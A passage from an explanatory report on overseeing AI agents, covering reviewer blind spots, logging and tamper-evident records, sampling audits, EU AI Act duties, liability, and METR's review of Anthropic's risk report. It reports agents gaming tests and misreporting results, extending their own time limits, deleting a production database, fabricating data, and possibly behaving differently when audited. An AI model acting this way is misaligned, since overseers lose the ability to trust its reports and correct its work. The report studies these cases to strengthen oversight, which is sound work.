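| Sound changes | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Two out of three alarms are false, but the AI reviewer still saves most of the checking time. At 25 minutes per change, a person needs 58 hours to check the flagged changes, which is 14% of the 417 hours needed to check all 1,000. If that person recognises half the defects they look at, they find about 22 this way, compared with 25 if they checked everything.

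The saving depends on the reviewer continuing to take the alarms seriously. If so many false alarms led the reviewer to dismiss flags after a glance, the detection rate could fall well below half.

At the software company that told staff to double their output, AI reviews became common while people commented on a smaller share of changes. The company's records don't show whether the AI reviewers found the errors that people had stopped looking for. A firm could test this by planting known errors in a few changes and counting how many its AI reviewer flags. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, the kind that Litvak's systems missed.

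### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1%, provided that the errors the first misses are no harder than average for the second to find. Out of 1,000 errors, the first would miss 100, and the second would miss 10 of those.

Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors break a rule that neither reviewer knows, like the accountant's rounding rule. Both reviewers miss all 50. Each also misses 50 of the other 950, so each still misses 10% overall.

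| How the misses are related | Errors that both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both lack the same rule, but otherwise independent | About 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) |
| Identical | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

In the middle case, a third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the total only from 53 to about 50, and adding more reviewers would not reduce it further. Telling one of them the missing rule could remove most of those 50.

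Real reviewers share blind spots. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the human testers did worse than usual on the commands the classifier had missed. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can produce false confidence for this reason, but they base the warning on economic theory and don't measure how often models make the same mistakes.

Luthra and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how well AI systems check each other. To check a Claude model's labels for events in their records, they had two OpenAI models and a person label a sample of 86 events. Each OpenAI model agreed with the Claude model on 91% of the labels, while the person agreed on 66%. The models may have followed the written definitions more closely than the person did. But they may have shared a misreading, even though they came from different companies, so their agreement is weaker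 evidence of correct labels than it looks.

Two reviewers with unrelated weaknesses can still fail together if the author can keep trying until something passes both. The false Collatz disproof relied on two separate bugs. An agent that can resubmit its work to the same two AI reviewers a hundred times may find a version that both accept even though the fault remains.

A second check adds little if it differs from the first only in which model runs it. One reviewer could read the code and the original request without the agent's explanation, while another compares the invoices with the accountant's examples without seeing the code. The two reviewers would then be less likely to miss a fault for the same reason.

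### A scientist and a team of agents

The X-ray experiments by Luthra and colleagues illustrate these differences. At an X-ray facility in New York State, one scientist directed a team of Claude agents that mapped how tiny rods pack together in a film. A lead agent passed work to four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and wrote reports. The three sessions took more than 50 hours of active work.

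An AI audit of the complete transcripts found 392 corrections and traced who made each error and who caught it first. The scientist caught 57 of the errors, or 15%.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' errors caught by the scientist | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Lead agent's errors caught by the scientist | 23% | 5% | 17% |
| Lead agent's errors caught by a specialist | 30% | 59% | 25% |
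| Lead agent's errors it caught itself | 47% | 36% | 58% |

The lead agent caught many of its own errors, so self-review can be useful when new results keep arriving that might contradict an earlier claim. In the second session, the lead had a much smaller context window, and its software summarised and discarded earlier text 21 times. The specialists then corrected many of its statements about their own programs, because they still had facts that the lead had probably lost.

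The scientist often found errors of another kind. Agents usually diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the plots made physical sense. In the third session, the agents had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead confirmed the setting but did not check whether it had any effect. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart, and a specialist then found the fault in the code.

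The agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors that the audit attributed to the scientist, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

The audit leaves out errors that everyone missed, so these percentages aren't detection rates. The transcripts also show only who caught an error first, so an agent might later have found some of the errors the scientist caught. The audit covered one scientist at one facility, and the shares could be quite different elsewhere. Still, a laboratory that removed the scientist because agents caught 85% of the known errors would lose the reviewer most likely to notice that a plot made no physical sense.

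## Keeping logs and auditing a sample of the work

The X-ray researchers could work out who made and who caught each error because they had complete transcripts of the sessions. Engineers call such a step-by-step record of a run, with every tool call and its result, a trace. An audit is an examination of past work or records by someone who did not produce or approve them. With good records, a firm can audit a few hundred runs and estimate how many of the rest are faulty, whether it has 10,000 runs or a million.

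### What a usable record contains

Someone who wasn't there should be able to learn from the record who asked for the work, which agent and version did it, which instructions applied, what each tool call did and returned, who approved what, and what changed as a result. The invented example below shows the main entries from a record of the web shop's tax change.

| Time | Event | Detail |
|---|---|---|
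| 10:02 | Request from the developer | Charge the delivery country's tax rate |
| 10:02 | Agent and permissions | Coding agent 4.1. May edit project files and run tests. Must ask before changing the database |
| 10:02 | Instructions | Project instruction file, version 41 |
| 10:19 | Test run | 47 passes, 1 failure: expected tax €0.59, got €0.60 |
| 10:21 | Edit to a test file | Expected tax changed from €0.59 to €0.60 |
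| 10:22 | Test run | 48 passes |
| 10:24 | Permission prompt | Add a column to the orders table. Developer approved after 4 seconds |
| 10:24 | Database command | New column in 18,204 orders |
| 10:25 | Agent's report | "Tax change complete. All 48 tests pass." |

The report is true, but the last test passes only because the agent replaced the accountant's correct figure with the program's wrong one. A developer won't learn this from the report alone. The diff shows the edit to the test, but the developer may mistake it for a correction unless they also read the entry from 10:19. The record also shows that the developer took four seconds to approve a change to 18,204 orders, which is useful if somebody later asks how carefully the firm reviews such changes.

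Version numbers help when someone finds a fault months later. If version 41 of the instruction file contained a wrong rule, the firm can find every run that loaded that version and check those first. The record should also include any summary the software made when the context window filled up. These summaries often leave out limits the user has set, and an auditor who can't see the summary might conclude that the agent ignored an instruction that was no longer in its context.

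### Why the agent's summary is no substitute

An agent's summary can leave out how it got its result. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who read only the results would have no reason to suspect this, but the edit would appear in a log.

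A summary can also be false. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. According to Yan and colleagues, the agent had earlier fabricated data and test results, and after the deletion it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A user who believed that report might not have tried to restore the data.

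Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning didn't reflect what had driven their actions. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) count an agent's work as verifiable only if people can check whether it succeeded, what side effects it had and whether it followed the rules, using evidence from outside the model's own account.

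An auditor can still use the summary as a guide to a long log, looking for the entries that support each claim. A program can do some of this checking for every run, for example by listing the runs in which the agent edited a test and then reported that all tests passed.

Even a full log mostly records what an agent did and seldom why. Passi and Singh found that users often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint, partly because the relevant records are scattered among plans, tool calls and memory. An auditor may therefore be able to tell that the agent changed the expected tax, which is enough to correct the invoices, but not whether it misunderstood the test or changed the figure just to make it pass.

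### Protecting the record from alteration

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or the person whose work it records, can change it. The software around the agent should therefore write the log and store it where the agent has no permission to edit or delete anything. Otherwise an agent like the one that erased PocketOS's database and backups could erase the log too.

The firm can also make changes to the log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. Each log entry can include the code of the entry before it. If someone then alters the entry from 10:21, its code no longer matches the copy in the entry from 10:22. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later codes, so the firm should regularly send the latest code to someone outside the firm, where that person can't change it.

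Hash codes can't reveal an action that was never entered in the agent's log. To find one, an auditor needs a record from another source. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that both the company that runs an agent and the provider of a tool it uses can keep logs. An auditor could, for example, check the email service's records for messages that are missing from the agent's log.

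### Identifiers for agents

To match records from two companies, an auditor has to know which agent each entry refers to. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers together with activity logs. An identifier is a label attached to what an agent produces, such as a line of text in its request to a website or a watermark in an image. It can identify a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. Identifiers and logs both extended existing practice, since watermarks could already label AI-generated text, images and audio, and many fields already kept activity logs.

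The identifier could link to an "agent card", which might list the underlying system's test results and earlier incidents, the agent's own tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If someone reported an agent for financial fraud, a regulator could use the identifier on the transaction to find the agent's card, then ask the company running the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

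Chan and colleagues also proposed real-time monitoring, in which a program flags suspicious actions as they happen. The company could pause an agent after an unusually large payment until the user confirmed it, much as banks freeze accounts when they suspect fraud. Because the program has to flag actions immediately, it works best for clear rules such as spending limits. Logs are more useful for problems that nobody recognised at the time.

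The paper recommended further study of these measures, not immediate adoption. One gap is that people can run downloadable models themselves, with no company to attach an identifier or keep a log. Firms that rent out computing power might notice a large operation of this kind, but probably not a single agent running on someone's own computer.

Developers have since built common standards for connecting agents. The Model Context Protocol links models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents from different makers exchange tasks. Zhu and Cai conclude from evidence up to August 2026 that both make it easier to combine systems but don't make it safe to delegate to those systems. A standard defines the format of messages, but a product may still implement it badly.

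Structured connections make logging easier. When an agent sends a service a request in a fixed format, the service can check who is calling and record the exact request. If the agent instead clicks through a website as a person would, somebody may have to reconstruct what each click did from screenshots. However, Zhu and Cai list accountability between agents as a subject for future research.

### The conflict with privacy

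A detailed log of an agent's work is also a record of the person it works for. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of people's activities, companies or governments could use the logs for surveillance. An employer could also use them to monitor its staff. Logs may also contain other people's personal data, such as the names and addresses of the shop's customers, in which case data protection law applies to the logs.

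Some business customers want the provider of a model to keep no logs. The provider can still monitor in real time, just as a chat service can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. But without logs, nobody can audit the work later. In 2024, Google offered a version of this option that still kept logs for 72 hours.

Some harms take much longer than that to appear. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires staff. Each decision may look reasonable, and a bias may show only when somebody compares hundreds of decisions made over several years. The company may have replaced the agent by then, so it may have to keep the logs for longer than it keeps the agent. Each extra year of storage also leaves more data for thieves to steal and for managers to snoop through.

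Limiting what each person sees can reduce the conflict. Chan and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail: totals, records without names, and records that identify people. In the shop, everyone could see how many runs had failed tests, an auditor could read individual runs with codes in place of customers' names, and somebody investigating a complaint could ask for one customer's name and give a reason. Sampling also helps, because an auditor who checks 300 runs doesn't need to open the others.

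### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI for certain uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's coding agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but an agent that screened the shop's job applicants probably would.

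*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

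These duties were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for the products in Annex I. An amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

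Article 12 is much less specific than the web shop example. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events are relevant.

Both providers and deployers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months of logs would be too little to audit a hiring agent whose bias takes years to show.

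Logs are useful only if someone can find the right one. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A firm can test this by picking an invoice from several months ago and timing how long it takes to find the agent run, instructions and approval behind it.

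### How many runs to check

Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain a serious fault, and an auditor checks runs at random and finds every fault in them. Each run has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that *n* runs are all sound is 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 runs, so an auditor who checks that many has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

Real reviewers miss faults. If *p* is the share of faulty runs and *d* is the detection rate, each run has a chance of *p* × *d* of producing a discovery, so the number of runs needed is roughly:

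*n* = 3 / (*p* × *d*)

The table gives the exact numbers for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

| Share of runs with a fault | Reviewer finds every fault | Reviewer finds half | Reviewer finds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 9,985 |

The total number of runs doesn't appear in the formula. At 25 minutes each, checking 299 runs takes about 125 hours, whether the firm has 10,000 runs or a million. Checking all of them would take about 4,200 hours in the first case and 417,000 in the second. This is the main reason auditing can keep up with agents when full review can't. In a small firm the saving is much smaller. If four of 400 runs are faulty, the auditor has to check 211 of them, more than half, for the same chance of finding one.

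If an auditor who would catch every fault checks *n* runs and finds none faulty, the firm can be 95% confident that the faulty share is below about 3/*n*. For a clean sample of 300, that limit is 1%, which could still mean nearly 100 faulty runs out of 10,000. If the auditor catches only 30% of faults, the limit for the same sample rises to 3.3%.

The firm can use the faults an auditor finds to estimate the share of all runs that are faulty. If the auditor finds faults in 3 of 300 runs, or 1%, and typically catches half of all faults, the true share is probably about 2%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three discoveries, and anything from 0.4% to 5.8% is plausible.

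All these figures assume that the sampled items are independent. Yan and colleagues found that errors within a run tend to follow one another, so an auditor should sample whole runs, not single steps. If the errors are concentrated in 1% of runs, an auditor who checks 30 steps in each of ten runs will have checked 300 steps but will have only about a 10% chance of including a run with errors.

### Measuring what the reviewers miss

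The formulas require a detection rate, and reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to it. A firm can measure the rate by planting errors in finished work and counting how many the reviewers find. If it plants 40 and they find 12, their detection rate is about 30%. If they also found six real errors in the same work, there were probably about 20, of which they missed 14. With only 40 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 47%, so the number of real errors could be from about 13 to 36.

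Planted errors that are easier to find than real ones make reviewers look better than they are, so it is safer to reuse errors that once got past a review, including omissions. The firm also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the work. If it plants so many that reviewers expect one in every batch, they may look harder than usual, which would make the measured detection rate too high.

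Two people can also estimate how many errors they missed, without planting any, by reviewing the same work independently. Say the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If that reviewer catches two-thirds of all errors, the 20 they found imply a total of about 30. The reviewers found 25 different errors between them, so they probably both missed about five.

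This estimate is too low when the reviewers share a blind spot. In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, 50 broke a rule that neither reviewer knew, and each reviewer found 900 of the other 950. About 853 errors would then be on both lists, and the method would estimate a total of 950, missing the 50 that neither reviewer could recognise.

The estimate is too high when the reviewers look for different things. One might find 12 errors by reading the code and the other 10 by checking invoices, with only two in common. The method would then give an estimate of 60 errors, even if there were few beyond the 20 they had found. Pairing different kinds of review is good for finding errors, but a firm that wants to know how many remain should have two people do the same kind.

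### Checking risky work more often

A random sample gives every run the same chance of a check, but a mistake in the shop's help pages matters much less than one in its database. Checking an item is worthwhile when the expected loss averted exceeds the cost of the check:

*p* × *d* × *L* > cost of checking

As before, *L* is the loss if a serious error gets through. The figures below are invented and assume that a check finds half of all errors.

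| Work | Chance of a serious error | Loss if missed (minutes) | Loss averted by a check (minutes) | Cost of a check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a help page | 10% | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| Tax calculation | 2% | 5,000 | 50 | 25 |
| Change to the live database | 0.5% | 50,000 | 125 | 40 |

The firm should check every tax calculation and database change but only a few help pages, even though help pages are the most likely to contain errors.

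It shouldn't stop checking help pages altogether, because its estimate of their risk may be wrong or go out of date when the agent changes. Checking a small random sample of low-risk work is the only way to find out. Yan and colleagues' finding also suggests checking a larger share of an agent's work for a while after it makes a mistake.

When some runs are more likely to be checked than others, the firm has to correct for this in its totals. For example, it might check all 100 high-risk runs in a month and 45 of the other 900, and find four faults in the first group and one in the second. Each of the 45 stands for 20 runs, so the estimate is 4 + 20 = 24 faults in 1,000 runs, or 2.4%. Dividing five faults by 145 checks would give 3.4%. The correction removes this bias, but the estimate is still uncertain, because one fault among 45 runs is compatible with from one to about 106 faults among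 the 900.

### A trial in breast screening

The best test of this approach is a trial in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

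In the AI group, a program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images for the radiologists. The detection figures in the first row come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
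|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower in the AI group. That figure comes from an interim analysis, which *Augmentation or erosion?* says covered the first 80,033 women. Reading every examination only once would have cut the workload by about half, so only a small minority of examinations can have had a second reading.

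Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they include those the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but this could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI support would not increase such cancers by more than 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. These results suggest that radiologists did far less reading without missing many more cancers.

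The share of cancers found rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mainly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Some of these might otherwise have appeared only after the two years of follow-up, or never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks most of the gain was real, because most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial supports giving low-risk work less attention, but not skipping it, since a radiologist still read every examination. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much came from the marks on the images. The researchers could count missed cancers because they followed the women for two years, but most firms have no comparable way to learn what their reviewers missed, apart from complaints.

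Norwegian data show a weakness in sorting by risk. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied the same kind of scoring to 1,254 cancers. The program gave its top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of those diagnosed between screenings. Of the 26 cancers that received its lowest score, 23 were diagnosed between screenings.

A newer version of the program improved only where radiologists already did well. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share for cancers diagnosed between screenings stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible at screening, so no reader could have found them. Even so, a model used to choose which agents' work to check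 may be best at flagging the faults that people would have found anyway, which is another reason to keep checking a random sample of the work it doesn't flag.

### Harm that an audit misses

An audit happens after the work, so it can't undo irreversible harm. It can only make a repetition less likely.

Rare disasters will usually not appear in a sample. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 299. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the firm would have to check 29,956 runs, which at 25 minutes each is about six years of full-time work for one person. A clean audit therefore does not show that an agent with access to the live database will never delete it.

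Some problems aren't visible in any single run. Chan and colleagues mention agents at competing companies that together keep prices high, which an investigator could detect only by combining records from several companies. The shop can look for problems that span many runs by comparing totals. If the tax it charged on French orders last month doesn't roughly equal the French rate times French sales, something is wrong with the rate. This comparison probably wouldn't reveal the rounding fault, because amounts rounded up and down mostly cancel out.

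Logs offer no protection if nobody reads them. A program can search every log for a few warning signs, such as an edited test or a large deletion, and send any matches to an auditor. But it will miss any problem that doesn't show one of those signs, so the auditor still needs to read some runs from beginning to end.

The sampling formulas are also valid only if an agent works the same way whether or not anyone will inspect the result. An agent might work more carefully where it expects a check, perhaps because the instruction file mentions a weekly audit of the payment code or its notes record which work people have corrected before. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping its audit plans out of anything the agent reads and drawing the sample at random after the runs have finished. The sample has to cover every kind of run, because auditing the main agent's daytime work doesn't show what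 its subagents do at night.

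## Review by organisations, outside auditors and the law

An audit can show that reviewers miss most of the errors in an agent's work, but an auditor usually can't give those reviewers more time or stop the firm from using the agent. Managers can, and sometimes regulators and courts can too. Even so, many laws on automated decisions have relied on individual reviewers.

### Green's case against relying on a reviewer

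*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, court rulings, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen emphasise that an official may overrule the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of them defines it.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by adding somebody who clicks "approve". Officials who use their own judgement often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London made the opposite mistake, judging facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often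 as they were. Explanations can increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Green also argues that a human reviewer makes a doubtful system look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may never change a decision, and if it may change one, Green thinks the court should have asked whether the program was good enough.

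Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it. He would ban some uses outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. It would also have to test whether people can oversee the system, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would do the job. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

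### How far the argument applies to agents

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. The shop's accountant, by contrast, can work out the tax on an invoice, and human review of dictated medical notes removed most of the serious errors. The evidence therefore supports testing reviewers in each setting, but doesn't show that review always fails. Green calls it an open question whether review can be improved, and cites experiments in which people decided better when they had to make a preliminary judgement before seeing the algorithm's.

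Approving an agent in advance is also harder than approving a risk score. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so testing before release can't replace oversight while the agent works. An agency could approve an agent that issues refunds of up to €50 and has no other permissions. It would learn much less from testing an agent that can run any command on its computers, and it might have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

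Committees too can approve things without reading them. Green wants evidence that human oversight works before anyone relies on it, but he gives no comparable evidence that public approval leads to better decisions. His proposal has a clearer benefit when something goes wrong, because the managers who chose the system have already had to explain their choice.

### How a reviewer comes to carry the blame

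In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Taking the blame protects the system and those who built or chose it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The web shop could create one without meaning to. Suppose the owner wants 30 agent changes a day and tells the developer to review each of them. At 25 minutes per change, that would take twelve and a half hours. The developer starts approving changes after looking at each for a few seconds, and eventually one of them damages the orders database. The log shows who approved that change and how quickly, but not that the owner had set an impossible workload. Anyone who reads only the log will probably conclude that the developer was careless.

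Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who said, "What failed was a horrible investigation." The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had chosen to use the system.

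Suppliers of agents sometimes describe the user's role in a way that encourages the same result. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI's 2025 announcement of an agent, which told users "you're always in control", but a stop button alone doesn't give users that control.

Amazon attributed the 13-hour outage involving its Kiro agent to user error, because an engineer's access was broader than it should have been. It said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This rule dealt with a weakness that telling engineers to be more careful might not have fixed.

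### Measures inside an organisation

Passi and Singh advise firms to decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to repeat a task or contest its result. Firms should also count this work as part of those people's jobs and give them time for it. In the shop, the owner could let the accountant stop the day's invoices without asking anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures but don't test them. The evidence for the main ones comes mostly from other studies.

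| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| More time for each review | People who fixed silent defects had spent nearly twice as long on the task, partly because repairs take time |
| An approver who gains nothing from approval | No direct evidence for agents |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the study didn't test whether a break helps |
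| A second sign-off | Standard in breast screening, though the Swedish trial did at least as well with one reader for most images |
| Recording one's own view first | Better decisions in experiments with predictive algorithms |
| Feedback on missed errors | People resolved more silent defects after seeing their results, perhaps partly through practice |
| Incident reports | No direct evidence for agents |

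Separating the approver from the beneficiary is sensible even without a trial. A developer whose bonus depends on finishing the tax change has a reason to accept it, while the accountant, who will have to correct any wrong invoices, has a reason to look for faults. A firm with one developer can't separate every role, but it can for the few changes that would be expensive to get wrong. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend removing targets that reward volume, such as the software company's order to double output.

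A second sign-off can add little if each reviewer relies on the other. Suppose one careful reviewer finds half of all errors. Two who work independently and just as carefully would find 75%. But if each is less careful because a colleague will also check, and finds only 30%, together they would find 51%, hardly more than one careful reviewer alone. Asking the second reviewer to decide before seeing the first one's verdict should reduce this risk.

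Passi and Singh want incident reports to cover not just breaches and obvious damage but also cases where a wrong method happened to give an acceptable number, as with the laboratory's fruit flies. Staff will probably file fewer reports if managers use each one to find someone to punish.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording how long reviewers take and what they reject is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows the firm records time could also leave a change open while doing something else, so the recorded time would overstate how long the review took.

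### What Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require

The EU's AI Act makes some of these measures legal duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely with a button or similar control.

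Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and give those people support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The law makes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A European police force in Detroit's position might therefore be exempt from the two-person check.

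These duties, like the logging duties, will apply from December 2027 to uses such as biometric identification and hiring, and from August 2028 to regulated products.

The Act requires a provider to specify oversight measures, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 26 does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out. That reading may be too pessimistic. The deployer has to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26 refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A court would probably expect the deployer to implement those measures in some form.

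Their other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that Article 14 assumes a person can follow the system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it. An agent may act too fast for that, and stopping it doesn't restore a deleted database. Someone also has to specify in advance what should trigger an automatic stop. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that ran an office vending machine for Anthropic and lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. No single sale was an emergency, so it's hard to say which one should have triggered a stop.

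Many agents will also fall outside these rules, because they count as high-risk only for certain uses. It can be hard to tell which uses qualify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40%. For example, it may be unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff is providing vocational training. In most cases, the provider makes this judgement itself, and no regulator has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

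### Liability and insurance

Liability gives a firm a reason to check its agents even where no regulator requires it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website's chatbot gave about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

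The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or the loss of data that a business uses. If an agent charged the shop's customers the wrong tax or erased its orders, the shop would have to rely mainly on its contract with the supplier. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

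Some insurers are limiting what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Others have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for claims arising from AI tools that perform badly. The policy pays only if the insurer finds that the tool performed worse than it did at the start, so a single mistake isn't enough. A firm therefore needs to measure the tool's error rate before anything goes wrong, which it can do with random audits.

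### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can also examine the companies that build the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR has since reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other things, the risk that a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It divides its argument into separate claims, which makes it easier for outsiders to identify a weak one. Two of these claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" and that the company would probably limit the harm from flaws it already knows about. The report also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's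 own model, so this review isn't independent.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The main reason gets weaker as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

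Jurkovic and colleagues based the review only on the internal version of the report and described it as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was sound, but they couldn't check the report's descriptions against the underlying records. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

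Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. A veto can still influence a reviewer who wants to publish, though METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

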